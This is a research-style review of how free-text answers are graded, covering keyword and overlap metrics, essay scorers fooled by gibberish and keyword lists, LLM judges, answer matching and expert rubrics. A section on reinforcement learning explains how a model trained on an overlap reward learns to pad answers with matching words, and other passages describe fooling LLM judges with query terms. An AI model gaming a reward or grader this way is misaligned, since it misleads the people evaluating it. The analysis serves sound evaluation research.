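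The best-known attack came in 2014, when Les Perelman of MIT and three undergraduates wrote the BABEL generator, which turns up to three keywords into an essay of grammatical nonsense. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, says this took four weekly meetings. One essay submitted to e-rater included the claim that "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration". Perelman submitted BABEL essays to a GRE practice website and reports 38 scores, ranging from 4 to 6 on a six-point scale. Sixteen essays got a 6, and all but two of those were 950 to 999 words long. *BABEL Generator* also mentions an essay, not counted in the 38, that received a 0 and a warning that it was too long to score accurately.

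ETS repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018). The researchers generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays, and e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5. A newer version of e-rater gave many of them lower scores, though still far too high. The researchers then trained a separate program to detect BABEL essays, and it correctly classified all 41,260 essays in a mix of nonsense and genuine ones.

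Perelman replied that this solves a problem that doesn't exist, because no student can run BABEL in an exam room. In his view, the real danger is coaching that teaches students to write at length and memorise rare words. Cahill and colleagues cite some evidence against that, an experiment in which replacing up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms left 80 to 90% of the scores unchanged. Perelman objects that 5% is too few. Neither side has tested essays by students who had spent months preparing for the scoring program.

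Programs that score short answers for content are closer to technical question answering. Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020), in *Don’t take “nswvtnvakgxpm” for an answer*, trained two of them on high-school students' marked answers to ten questions, half of them in science. One program used short runs of letters and words and the answer's length, and the other was a neural network. Ding and colleagues then gave both programs 25,000 fake answers that should all have scored 0. These were made from random letters, random words, lists of nouns from the topic, shuffled versions of correct answers and text from an early language model.

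| | Program using runs of letters and words | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human marks on real answers (1 is perfect) | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Fake answers given 0, on average | 77% | 53% |

The neural network agreed more closely with teachers but was easier to fool, so agreement on ordinary answers doesn't predict how a scorer will treat unusual ones. Fake answers built from students' own vocabulary earned credit more often than those built from general English, and one of the programs gave at least partial credit to as many as 60% of the shuffled answers. The string in the paper's title received full marks on a chemistry question because it contains "kg" and letter pairs found in words like "constant", which the program had learned to associate with good answers.

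Ding and colleagues tried several defences on the program that used runs of letters and words:

- Adding information about grammatical structure raised the rejection rate by less than two percentage points.
- Removing single words and runs of letters as evidence stopped most of the fakes, but made the program less tolerant of students' spelling mistakes.
- Training on shuffled answers marked as wrong gave the best balance, though some fakes still passed.
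- A filter for non-words worked well on random letters and wrongly held back 3.6% of real answers.
- A filter based on how predictable the words were held back more than half of the real answers.

In *Get IT Scored Using AutoSAS*, Kumar, Aggarwal and colleagues (2020) trained their scorer from the start to resist answers that could earn marks for vocabulary alone. They jumbled some high-scoring answers, gave them the lowest mark and added them to the training data, along with good answers to other questions.

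Neural essay scorers have similar weaknesses. Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, altered essays by up to 25%, for example by inserting song lyrics or parts of speeches. Unrelated material raised the scores on average, while human raters took off three or four points out of ten for the alterations. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, deleted the 40% of words that contributed least to one program's scores, and the scores changed by less than 1%. They conclude that such programs behave like bag-of-words models, despite being designed to use context. They also trained detectors that caught most of the altered essays with over 90% accuracy.

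### Do ordinary answerers write word lists?

A defender of keyword scoring can reply that these attacks are artificial. Most people answer in sentences and try to be right, so a scorer that fails on gibberish may still work well on real exams.

Cahill and colleagues' data support this for one kind of gibberish. They ran their BABEL detector on 434,656 essays from real exams. It flagged 76 according to the paper's summary, but the table of results adds up to 90, or about one in 4,800. Human markers had given all but one of the flagged essays a 1 or judged them unfit to score. But the detector only looks for text like BABEL's and might miss coached or padded essays. Test-takers in exams like the GRE also know that a person will read their work, so they have little reason to try nonsense.

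In 2020, many American schoolchildren were taking online courses from a company called Edgenuity. A reader's comment on Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams* (2020) quotes the company's website as saying that some answers got 0% if they had no keywords and 100% if they had at least one, while others earned a percentage based on the number of keywords. Dana Simmons, a history professor, found her child in tears over a 50% mark on the first short-answer homework. By trial and error, Simmons worked out a method for her child, which The Independent quotes: "Two full sentences, followed by a word salad of all possibly applicable keywords." The method earned 100% on every assignment.

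For a question about Constantinople's position and the power of the Byzantine Empire, the list included "wealth", "caravan", "ship", "India" and "China", according to Techdirt. Simmons had guessed the rule from the correct answers, which the platform displayed at the end. Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system* describes other pupils who earned full marks by pasting the question into the answer box. These are anecdotes, and nobody has published how many pupils did this, but they show that ordinary test-takers can start writing word lists within days of learning that a program gives marks for them. The two opening sentences would probably get past a filter for random words.

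The reply also covers only lists, gibberish and padding. Someone can reverse a relation, leave out "not" or confuse two units in good faith and in full sentences. In Zhao and Li's data on school science, more than half of the answers that passed on word overlap were officially incorrect, and those students had no reason to write for a word-overlap score.

### When a model trains on the score

Developers can train a language model to score well without giving it the scoring rule. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each question, a program gives each one a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. If the reward is an overlap metric, the model learns whatever habits raise that metric.

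For token F1, a short calculation shows what those habits are. Suppose a response has A tokens and shares S of them with a reference of R tokens, so its F1 is 2S/(A + R). The model could add one more word, which has a probability p of matching another word in the reference. Treating S and R as known, the expected F1 becomes 2(S + p)/(A + R + 1). This is higher than before if:

p > S/(A + R), which is half the current F1

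If a model's answer has an expected F1 of 0.4, adding any word with more than a 20% chance of being in the reference raises the expected score, even if the word makes the sentence false. If the reward is token recall, adding any word that might match raises the expected score, so the reward places no limit on the answer's length.

Training on such a reward can still improve correctness for a time. Suppose correctness and similarity of wording contribute independently to a response's reward, and their contributions are normally distributed with variances of 1 and 3. If training favours the responses with the highest reward, a quarter of the initial gain in reward comes from correctness and three-quarters from closer wording. Once the answers are as correct as the model can make them, any further gain must come from wording.

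Experiments have had mixed results. In *BLEUBERI* (2025), Chang, Kim and colleagues used BLEU as the reward for training models to follow general instructions. These models did about as well on four benchmarks as models trained with a reward model (a separate model that learns to predict people's preferences), and human raters judged the two sets of responses to be of similar quality. The reference answers were good and the models could already write fluently, so matching the references more closely probably improved the answers. BLEU also requires matching runs of words, so a bare list of terms is a poor strategy. But following general instructions is a different skill from explaining a mechanism correctly.

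Zongxia Li and colleagues found that people preferred long answers from models trained with a learned scorer to those from models trained with ROUGE-L or BERTScore (*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, 2025). In an earlier experiment, Paulus, Xiong and Socher trained one version of a news summariser using ROUGE-L alone as the reward (*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, 2017). It had higher ROUGE scores than their other versions, but people found its summaries the least readable. Combining the reward with ordinary training on human-written summaries largely fixed the readability problem.

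Developers who train a model on an overlap score can no longer rely on that score to test it. Training on BLEU should raise BLEU whether or not the answers become more accurate, so developers need to check accuracy with a measure they didn't use in training.

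## Do language-model graders solve the problem?

A language model can recognise that brine staying liquid below zero explains why salt melts ice, even though that answer shares only one word with the reference. It can also notice that "Salt raises the freezing point of water" is false. How reliably it does either depends on what it sees when it grades. Researchers use three procedures, and often call all of them "LLM-as-a-judge":

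- **Judging without a reference.** The model sees the question and the response, and decides whether the response is correct. To grade the false answer about salt, it has to know what salt does to the freezing point.
- **Answer matching.** The model also sees the reference answer, and decides whether the response means the same. It can fail the false answer without knowing any chemistry, because "raises" contradicts "lowers".
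- **Rubric grading.** The model sees a list of criteria with marks attached. For the salt question, it might give one mark for saying that the freezing point changes and another for saying that it falls. Many rubrics also include a reference answer.

### Choosing an answer and producing one

Many test makers avoid grading free text by using multiple choice. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that multiple choice changes the task. A model that generates an answer sees only the question, and the grader has to decide whether the response belongs to the set of correct answers. If that set has one member, exact match is enough. Usually it contains too many wordings to list, and sometimes several different answers.

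In a multiple-choice test, the model receives Q with one member of A and several wrong answers, and gets the mark if it picks the right one. This makes grading trivial, but the model only has to pick out a correct answer, not produce one, and it may be able to do that without reading the question.

Chandak and colleagues measured how often a model can pick the correct answer from the choices alone. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, to do this without seeing the questions, then tested it the same way on new items.

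| Test | Accuracy from the choices alone | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 83% | 50% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 39% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 41% | 10% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 34% | 10% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 51% | 10% |

MMLU-Pro has ten choices per question, compared with four in MMLU, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong ones. More choices make guessing harder, but the generated choices seem to differ from the correct answers in ways a model can learn. Suppose the trained model could spot the answer to a share s of the questions and guessed the rest. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro would then be s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.41, so s is 0.34. The same calculation gives 0.19 for MMLU, so by this rough measure the extra choices nearly doubled the share of questions open to a shortcut.

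This shows that shortcuts exist, but it doesn't show that models rely on them when they can also read the question. Without the special training, the same model got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the choices alone. Still, a multiple-choice score can include what Messick called construct-irrelevant easiness, so it is a poor replacement for a word count if the aim is to measure understanding.

### Grading with and without the answer

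To compare grading methods, researchers need to know which responses are correct. Chandak and colleagues began with MATH, a set of competition problems, because a program can check whether two mathematical expressions are equal. They graded one model's responses to the hardest problems using several methods and compared each set of grades with the program's.

They measured agreement with Scott's π, which allows for agreement by chance:

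π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If m is the average of the two pass rates, chance agreement is m² + (1 − m)². Suppose 70% of responses are correct and a useless grader passes all of them. It agrees with the truth 70% of the time, but m is 0.85, so chance agreement is 0.745 and π is −0.18.

| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek v3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
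| Answer matching by a small Qwen3 model (1.7 billion) | 0.97 |
| Judging without a reference by DeepSeek v3 | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, with a separate true-or-false verdict on each choice | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Picking the choice the model rates as the likeliest continuation | 0.07 |

About half of the responses were correct. At that rate, a grader with a π of 0.97 misgrades about 1.5% of responses, one with a π of 0.72 about 14%, and one with a π of 0.26 roughly a third. The two DeepSeek v3 results show the effect of the reference answer most clearly, because the grader is the same model in both. A model about 400 times smaller did better with the reference than DeepSeek v3 did without it. A grader with the reference only has to check whether two answers are equivalent, such as 0.5 and 1/2, rather than more or less solve the problem.

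The true-or-false version of multiple choice gave the model an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But its agreement score (π) was only 0.43, because it misgraded many individual responses. In ordinary multiple choice, 85% of the errors were false passes, in which the model picked the right choice but could not produce the answer without seeing the choices.

Mathematical expressions don't need a language model to match them, so the tests in ordinary language matter more here. Chandak and colleagues removed the answer choices from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and from a sample of 800 MMLU-Pro questions. Four models answered in free text, and two of the researchers separately compared about 800 responses per test with the reference answers, using web searches and calculators. The researchers kept only the questions that both graders considered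 specific enough to answer without choices and that had only one correct answer, which left 126 from GPQA-Diamond and 493 from MMLU-Pro.

On both tests, larger models that compared answers with a reference, such as DeepSeek v3 and Llama 4 Scout, agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Qwen3-4B came close. Judges without a reference did worse, and multiple choice did worse still. More than 80% of the strongest judges' errors were wrong answers marked correct.

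These results also weaken the practical case for overlap metrics. Testing 17 models with answer matching cost no more than testing them with multiple choice, because models write longer responses when they see the choices. Researchers who want to keep a fixed copy of the grader also need less hardware for a matcher as small as Qwen3-4B than a larger one would need.

But the human graders also compared responses with the reference instead of working out the answers themselves. The study therefore shows that models match answers to a reference about as well as people do, but not that either can recognise a correct answer when the reference is bad. The filtering also removed questions with several correct answers and sharply reduced the numbers of law, psychology and history questions. Most technical explanations are harder to match than the short answers that remained. When GPT-5 and Claude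 graded astronomy derivations and explanations in Lama and colleagues' study, they disagreed about almost 40% of the answers from two of the models tested.

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026), a combined analysis of 890 results on short-answer scoring, gives a less favourable picture of model grading in general. How hard people found a scoring task had no detectable effect on how well models did it, and some of the easiest tasks for people were the hardest for models. A test maker therefore can't assume that a model will grade a question well because it looks easy to mark. Models that generate text token by token, as GPT does, also agreed less with human markers than encoder models, which process a whole text at once, by an average of 0.37 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

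### What the rubric contributes

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested longer answers, using 24 open questions from Taiwanese national exams in subjects including physics, geography and English. (This is a different Lin from the one who introduced ROUGE.) Two fairly cheap models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered the questions at three levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before replying. The same six combinations of model and effort level then graded every answer three times.

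Lin measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers. It is 1 if every judge gives an answer the same score, and falls towards 0 as scores depend more on the judge. Across all 24 questions, differences between answers accounted for 95.6% of the variation and differences between judges for 0.2%. Larger, more expensive models gave almost the same scores.

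Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions. Reliability was 0.880 with the official answer and the detailed criteria, and 0.888 with the official answer alone, so the criteria made no measurable difference. When Lin removed the official answer as well, reliability fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks.

The damage varied by question. The judges still separated stronger answers from weaker ones on a mathematics question and a civics question that they could work out for themselves. On questions they could check only against the official answer, the spread between the writers shrank to about a third of its previous size. Without a reference, the grader's own knowledge of the subject matters again, as it did for DeepSeek v3 on MATH.

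These results don't show that criteria are useless. Only five of the 12 questions had clearly separated the writers in the first place, and three had no published official answer to keep. Competent models wrote all the answers, so few answers may have contained the mistakes that criteria are good at catching, such as listing the right parts but getting the direction of heat flow wrong.

No human marker scored the answers either, and Lin points out that judges can agree and all be wrong. Zhao and Li's study of school science found this happening. Three models graded each answer from 0 to 4 on five qualities, and their average scores correlated at about 0.9 with one another. With a pass mark of 3, GPT disagreed with the official label on 154 of the 996 answers, DeepSeek on 159 and Qianwen on 169. All three were wrong together on 89 answers, compared with the roughly four expected if their errors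 had been independent.

Some of the 89 cases may be mistakes in the official labels, or partly correct answers that the labels treat more strictly than the models do. Either way, a panel of similar judges would not have flagged them. Averaging the scores from all three models produced 156 errors, no better than GPT alone.

### Does vocabulary still earn marks?

Zhao and Li's results suggest that model graders handle reversed relations much better than word counts do. The models gave answers officially labelled as contradicting the reference an average of between 1.1 and 1.5 out of 4, compared with about 2.5 for partly correct answers and about 3.1 for correct ones. The models scored five qualities, and their scores for relating the concepts correctly followed the correctness labels most closely. Scores for mentioning the right concepts followed the labels less closely in nearly every comparison.

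Some models can still give credit for matching words alone. The clearest experiments come from search-engine research, in which a model judges how well a passage answers a query. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) noted that query words seemed to sway the judges, and tested this by scattering them through irrelevant passages and strings of random words. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that models systematically overrated irrelevant passages that contained the query's terms.

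Yu and colleagues went on to separate words from meaning. They took passages that both people and models had rated irrelevant, and added one sentence at the beginning. For the query "do goldfish grow", the sentence was one of these:

- an answer in other words, saying that these orange cyprinids keep getting bigger throughout their lives;
- an empty sentence, saying that "goldfish" and "grow" appear together as an example of word grouping;
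- the query itself.

On a scale from 0 to 3, most of the models gave passages with the real answer a 1 or a 2, and rarely a 3. Gemma scored the empty sentence about as highly as the real answer, and when the researchers added only the query, it gave most passages a 3. Qwen gave most passages with the empty sentence a 0, and both Qwen and Mistral were fairly resistant to the repeated query. All four models were small (3 to 8 billion parameters) and had no reference answer to compare with, so these results are probably close to the worst case for a current grader.

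Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a scoring system built on stronger models from the GPT-5 series. The system scores students from 1 to 5 on how they would handle situations such as a dispute in a group project. The models identify features of each response, and a simpler statistical model turns those features into a score. Walsh and Ivan altered 545 responses and had the system score them again.

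| Addition to the response | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| A sentence naming the skill the question tests | 3.09 |
| A restatement of the scenario | 3.12 |
| A second copy of the whole response | 2.82 |
| A stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental | 3.28 |

Naming the skill did not raise scores, and neither did the restatement, which made responses 77% longer. Only the stock sentence raised them, and the gain was small. The standard deviation of scores also fell, from 1.17 to 1.02, which suggests that weak responses gained the most. Walsh and Ivan note that the sentence has some relevant content, so it may have deserved a little credit.

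The two researchers also paired responses with the wrong questions. These responses averaged 2.38 if the wrong question tested the same skill as the original and 1.69 if it tested a different skill. Only 35% of the different-skill responses received the minimum score. A student who wrote about collaboration in general could therefore earn marks without addressing the scenario. The test measures judgement, not technical knowledge, and both researchers work for the company that runs it.

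Answer matching should be harder to game, since the matcher checks for one particular answer. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) had models write padded, vague or self-contradictory answers to questions from GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. These answers generally scored lower than ordinary ones. Pass/fail matchers were harder to game than those that could give partial credit. One very small matcher, Gemma-2-2B, passed far too many answers, including every answer in some groups.

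The lower scores are weaker evidence of resistance than they appear. For one kind of answer, the instructions allowed the writing model to be inaccurate, so those answers may have been worse. A cleaner test would alter finished answers, as Walsh and Ivan did, and keep their content the same.

In Lin's study, longer answers to a question tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of at least 0.60 for every judge. This is more likely because they covered more of what the official answer required than because the judges rewarded length itself. If the judges had rewarded length, Claude Sonnet 5 should have scored well above GPT-5.6 Luna, since it wrote more than twice as much. Their average scores were nearly the same, at 0.875 for Sonnet and 0.868 for Luna.

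Test makers can also reintroduce the weakness of keyword metrics through the instructions they give the judge. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *ChemInsight*, tested models on 203 chemistry questions and used a language model to grade the written explanations. Where a question has a keyword list, they instruct the judge to look for those words or "content with similar meanings". The score rises with the number of keywords covered, from zero for none to full marks for all. This is still keyword recall, except that it accepts synonyms. The judge would recognise "boils off" as "evaporates", but a trainee who named all five parts of a refrigerator and reversed the heat flow would still cover the whole list.

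The judge must also give zero for factual errors and require a clear explanation of each keyword, which might catch the trainee. However, the keyword rule is in a section of the instructions marked highest priority, and Hu and colleagues do not report how the judge resolved conflicts between these rules.

One of their own questions asks why two similar molecules react differently. The reference answer explains that a three-atom ring is under large tension and a four-atom ring under small tension. A note on the question awards full credit for any one of five key phrases, including "large tension", so a response that assigned the large tension to the wrong ring could still get full credit.

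### Separating formal answers from explanations

*ChemArgus* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) divides the grading of its chemistry problems between a program and a language model, because language models are unreliable at checking whether two formulas describe the same molecule and programs are poor at judging explanations.

A program grades the formal answers, which are molecular structures, equations and calculated values. It converts each answer to a standard form and checks whether it is chemically equivalent to the reference, so two ways of writing the same molecule count as equal. This kind of check can accept 1.5 m for 150 cm and reject 3 mW for 3 MW, both of which the SQuAD rules got wrong.

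A language-model judge grades explanations one rubric point at a time, returning a verdict, the evidence for it and a confidence level for each point. People review the low-confidence and borderline cases.

Suppose a question asks how a refrigerator works and what temperature it should keep. A program can check the number and unit. The judge can then decide separately whether the response says that the refrigerant absorbs heat in the evaporator and whether it says that the refrigerant releases heat in the condenser. A response that only names the evaporator and condenser earns neither mark. As with a keyword list, marks from other points can still make up for a reversed heat flow, unless the test maker treats that error as an automatic fail.

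The human review depends on the judge being less confident when it is wrong. Yu and colleagues found almost no such difference in their small models. When those models graded passages from 0 to 3, their confidence averaged 0.87 to 0.99 for false passes and 0.90 to 0.99 for correct passes. Guo and colleagues used a much stronger judge, whose confidence may be a better guide to when it is wrong. They describe its agreement with human spot checks as high but give no figure.

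The judge was GPT-5.6-Sol, which was also one of the models tested. When given whole problems with images, it earned 23.2% of the marks, while Claude Opus 5 earned 53.8%. GPT-5.6-Sol could grade a model better at chemistry than itself because the rubric supplied the answers. If Claude Opus 5 solved a problem correctly by a method the rubric didn't cover, GPT-5.6-Sol would have difficulty recognizing that the solution was correct.

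### When the reference is wrong or incomplete

Improving the matcher does not fix errors in the reference answer. Suppose the reference for the road-salt question were "Salt melts ice by giving off heat", which is false. A perfect matcher would always fail a response that correctly explained that salt lowers the freezing point of water, and pass one that repeated the mistake. Khatore and colleagues tell their matcher that it need not assess whether a response is correct, only whether it agrees with the reference.

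Wrong references distort the scores of the best answerers most. Suppose 5% of references are wrong, the matcher is otherwise perfect, and wrong responses never match a wrong reference. The table shows the share of an answerer's failures that would then be false fails.

| Responses that are really correct | Responses that fail | Share of failures that are false fails |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5% | 5% |
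| 90% | 14.5% | 31% |
| 98% | 6.9% | 71% |

Most of the strongest answerer's apparent mistakes are errors in the test, and the usual checks would not reveal them. Lin's judges gave the official answers an average score of 0.990, but they would also give full marks to a wrong official answer because it would be compared with itself. Chandak and colleagues' graders rated whether each question was specific and had a single answer, but they assumed the reference answer was correct.

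An incomplete reference can cause a grader to fail correct answers even if everything in the reference is true, as with the falling-ball method for finding a building's height. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that answer matching cannot guarantee a correct grade for questions with several correct answers unless the test maker lists every distinct one. Hu and colleagues use stricter instructions, which give zero to a response that introduces a concept found in neither the question nor the reference, even if it is chemically true. They acknowledge that the judge may misgrade correct reasoning that departs from the reference.

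Some tasks are better graded without a reference answer. If a question asks for any network of points and lines that contains a loop, most correct answers will not match the reference. Checking a response for a loop is easy, so a program or a judge without a reference would do better than a grader that compares responses with a reference answer.

Incomplete references can also cause false passes. The response "Salt lowers the freezing point of water by warming it" includes everything in the original reference and adds a false explanation. The reference doesn't contradict that explanation, so a matcher that checks only for the reference's meaning may pass the response, while a judge that also applies some basic chemistry might reject it.

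A test maker could therefore check each procedure against the other by grading the same responses with a matcher and with a strong judge that has no reference, then reviewing the disagreements. When the matcher fails a response that the judge passes, the judge may have been too lenient, as Chandak and colleagues' judges often were, or the reference may be wrong or too narrow. Someone who knows the subject has to determine which explanation is correct.

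## What does expert grading add, and how much of it is needed?

An expert can judge how a mistake affects an answer, which a word count can't do because it only detects that a word is different. Suppose a question asks how to find a small puncture in a bicycle tyre, and the reference answer is "Remove the inner tube, pump it up, hold it under water and look for bubbles". The table compares token F1 with how a mechanic would grade the answers.

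| Response | Token F1 | Mechanic's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the inner tube, roll it up, hold it under water and look for bubbles | 0.93 | Wrong, because a tube with no air in it gives off no bubbles |
| Remove the inner tyre, pump it up, hold it under water and look for bubbles | 0.93 | Right, because everyone will know what "inner tyre" means |
| With plenty of air in the tube, run a wet hand round it and feel for a cold jet | 0.27 | Right, by a method the reference doesn't mention |

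In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) recorded what scientists noticed in a language model's answers about their own papers. One question asked how engineers had tested an array of microphones before putting it into service. A model developer on the team noted that the answer lacked detail and left out crucial information. The scientist identified the omission as the main early test, which had taught the engineers much of what they later used to improve the array. In another answer, the model expanded "BVI noise" as "Boundary Value Problem" instead of "Blade Vortex Interaction". It then gave a consistent explanation based on the wrong physics, which a non-expert might have believed.

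### How to run the grading

Experts can be careless or biased, so a sound procedure matters as much as their knowledge. Test makers should write the criteria before anyone sees the responses, or graders may adjust the standard to suit an answer they like. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) advise in *Autorubric* that each criterion should cover one thing and describe something a grader can observe. "Says that the tube must contain air" is better than "shows a good understanding of punctures". Test makers should also decide in advance which errors fail an answer outright. If a grader accepts a method that isn't in the criteria, the other graders need to know so they treat it the same way.

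Graders should not know who wrote a response, how the metric scored it or how anyone else judged it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, a 2026 audit of models that recommend films and products, acknowledges that its labelling form displayed a model judge's verdict, which biased the human labels towards it.

Two people should grade each answer separately, and the test makers should report how often they agreed before any discussion. A third expert can then settle the disputes. Cohen's kappa is a useful measure of agreement because it allows for chance. If each grader passes 90% of answers and they agree on 85%, kappa is only 0.17, because they would be expected to agree on 82% by chance.

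Asking graders for evidence also helps. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, paid online workers to check answers to search-engine questions against source paragraphs. Requiring the workers to highlight the text that supported their verdict substantially improved grading quality at no extra cost.

### Chemistry answers, one criterion at a time

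*Automated Long Answer Grading with RiceChem Dataset* (Sonkar, Ni and colleagues, 2024) introduced RiceChem, a collection of 1,264 exam answers to four questions from a college chemistry course. The answers average 120 words. Teaching assistants marked each answer true or false on six to eight criteria, with 27 criteria across the four questions.

One question gives the energies needed to remove the third, fourth and fifth electrons from silicon as 3,231, 4,356 and 16,091 kilojoules per mole. Students had to explain why each electron takes more energy to remove than the last, and why the fifth takes so much more. The fifth comes from an inner shell, where it is closer to the nucleus and is pulled more strongly. The criteria give separate credit for the smaller radius, the stronger charge and the link between potential energy and the energy of removal.

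Rao and Callison-Burch removed 24 blank answers from the collection and reanalysed the remaining 1,240. Their figures show that students were better at stating the relevant facts than at completing the argument.

| Question | Criterion | Answers that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon | The fifth electron comes from a shell with a smaller radius | 83.2% |
| Silicon | Fully explains how potential energy relates to the energy of removal | 41.9% |
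| Evidence for atoms | Mentions whole-number ratios | 93.0% |
| Evidence for atoms | Concludes that the indivisible unit of mass is the atom | 67.8% |

Neither paper reports overlap scores for these answers, so how often a word count would have rewarded the facts without the argument is unknown.

RiceChem is also an imperfect standard because its 27 criteria leave out the errors that the assistants had flagged, such as misleading statements and a miscalculated charge. An answer that meets every criterion but adds a false claim therefore looks perfect, so researchers can't use these criteria to test whether a metric catches fatal mistakes.

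Neither paper reports how often the assistants agreed with one another. When Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash grade 819 decisions, it matched the assistants on 80.7% of them. Without the rate of agreement between two assistants, readers can't tell whether that is poor or about as good as a person would do.

On one criterion, "partially explains" the energy relationship, the model and the assistants agreed on only 15.6% of answers. The model tended to give credit where the assistants had not, possibly because of the criterion's wording. A full explanation has its own criterion, worth about twice as many points, so the assistants probably ticked only one of the two. The model judged each criterion separately, and an answer that fully explains the relationship also meets the "partially explains" criterion. On a different criterion, which nearly every student met, agreement was 93.1%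 but kappa was 0.

### How often experts disagree

Xu, Song and colleagues hired experts in seven fields for *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023). The experts compared pairs of answers, some written by people and some by GPT-3, to questions from Reddit, and explained which was better and why. They made 260 judgements on 140 pairs. Each judgement took 15 to 30 minutes, and the total cost was $845.

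Xu and colleagues read 50 of these explanations and 50 by non-expert workers from an earlier study. Factual accuracy came up in 36 of the experts' explanations and 20 of the non-experts'. Completeness decided the choice for 12 experts and 6 non-experts, while non-experts cared more about whether an answer was concise and specific. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups. The two groups judged answers to different questions, so the comparison is only approximate.

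Pairs of experts chose the same answer about 80% of the time, and kappa ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. The experts often agreed about an answer's qualities but weighed them differently, so Xu and colleagues do not see the disagreement as a failure by the experts. Test makers can avoid some of this disagreement by asking whether an answer is correct instead of which answer is better.

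The automatic metrics were poor at predicting which answer experts preferred. Choosing the longer answer matched the experts' preference 68% of the time, compared with 58% for ROUGE and 57% for BERTScore. The ten-point gap between length and ROUGE could be chance, because ROUGE was tested on only 109 pairs, and on some other collections length did no better than ROUGE. Still, a developer would have no good reason, based on these results, to use either metric instead of counting words.

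Disagreement between experts limits how well any metric can appear to perform, as with the business specialists' marks in *EuroExec*. Suppose each expert is right with probability a, and their errors are independent. Two experts then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². If they agree on 80% of answers, a is 0.89, so a perfect metric would appear wrong on 11% of answers when scored against a single expert. Having a third expert decide the 20% of answers in dispute would raise the accuracy of the final verdicts to about 96%.

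That calculation fails if experts make the same mistakes. In Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study, ten scientists first read the model's answers without guidance, and all ten noticed places where it had misinterpreted a paper. Only one noticed invented citation details, after seeing errors in their own name. With a checklist, eight found such errors according to the paper's table, but the text names only five. Two experts without the checklist could easily have agreed that those citations were correct.

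Experts can also reward a wrong answer for covering more. One of Xu and colleagues' experts preferred an explanation of baldness because it gave environmental as well as hormonal causes. The environmental cause it gave was that the top of the head gets more sun, which is not an established explanation for the pattern of hair loss.

### Correcting a cheap metric

Experts need to grade only a sample of the answers to estimate how often a keyword or token-overlap metric is wrong. Testers can then use that estimate to correct the metric's pass rate.

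Let t be the share of a model's answers that are really right. Let T be the true-pass rate, the share of right answers that the metric passes, and F the false-pass rate, the share of wrong answers that it passes. Right answers contribute tT to the observed pass rate p, and wrong answers contribute (1 − t)F:

p = tT + (1 − t)F = F + t(T − F)

Solving for t gives the correction:

true rate = (observed pass rate − false-pass rate) / (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

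Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language-model graders, but it works for any pass/fail score, including a keyword count with a pass mark.

Suppose a keyword metric passes 60% of the answers from each of two models, A and B. It passes 85% of each model's right answers, but it passes a larger share of B's wrong answers because they contain more of the listed terms.

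| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed pass rate | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| True-pass rate | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| False-pass rate | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Corrected rate | 0.35 / 0.60 = 58% | 0.20 / 0.45 = 44% |

Suppose model A gives 1,000 answers, of which 583 are right and 417 are wrong. 496 of the right answers and 104 of the wrong ones pass. That makes 600 passes in total, which confirms the result.

Chaganty and colleagues compared ROUGE-L scores with human judgments on 1,455 answers to search questions. Their data show how large the correction can be for a real overlap metric.

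| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L above 0.5 | 285 | 19 |
| ROUGE-L below 0.5 | 815 | 336 |

With a pass mark of 0.5, the metric passes 285 of 1,100 correct answers (a true-pass rate of 0.26) and 19 of 355 incorrect ones (a false-pass rate of 0.05). It passes only 21% of all answers, but after correcting for these two rates, the estimated share of correct answers is (0.21 − 0.05) / (0.26 − 0.05), or 76%.

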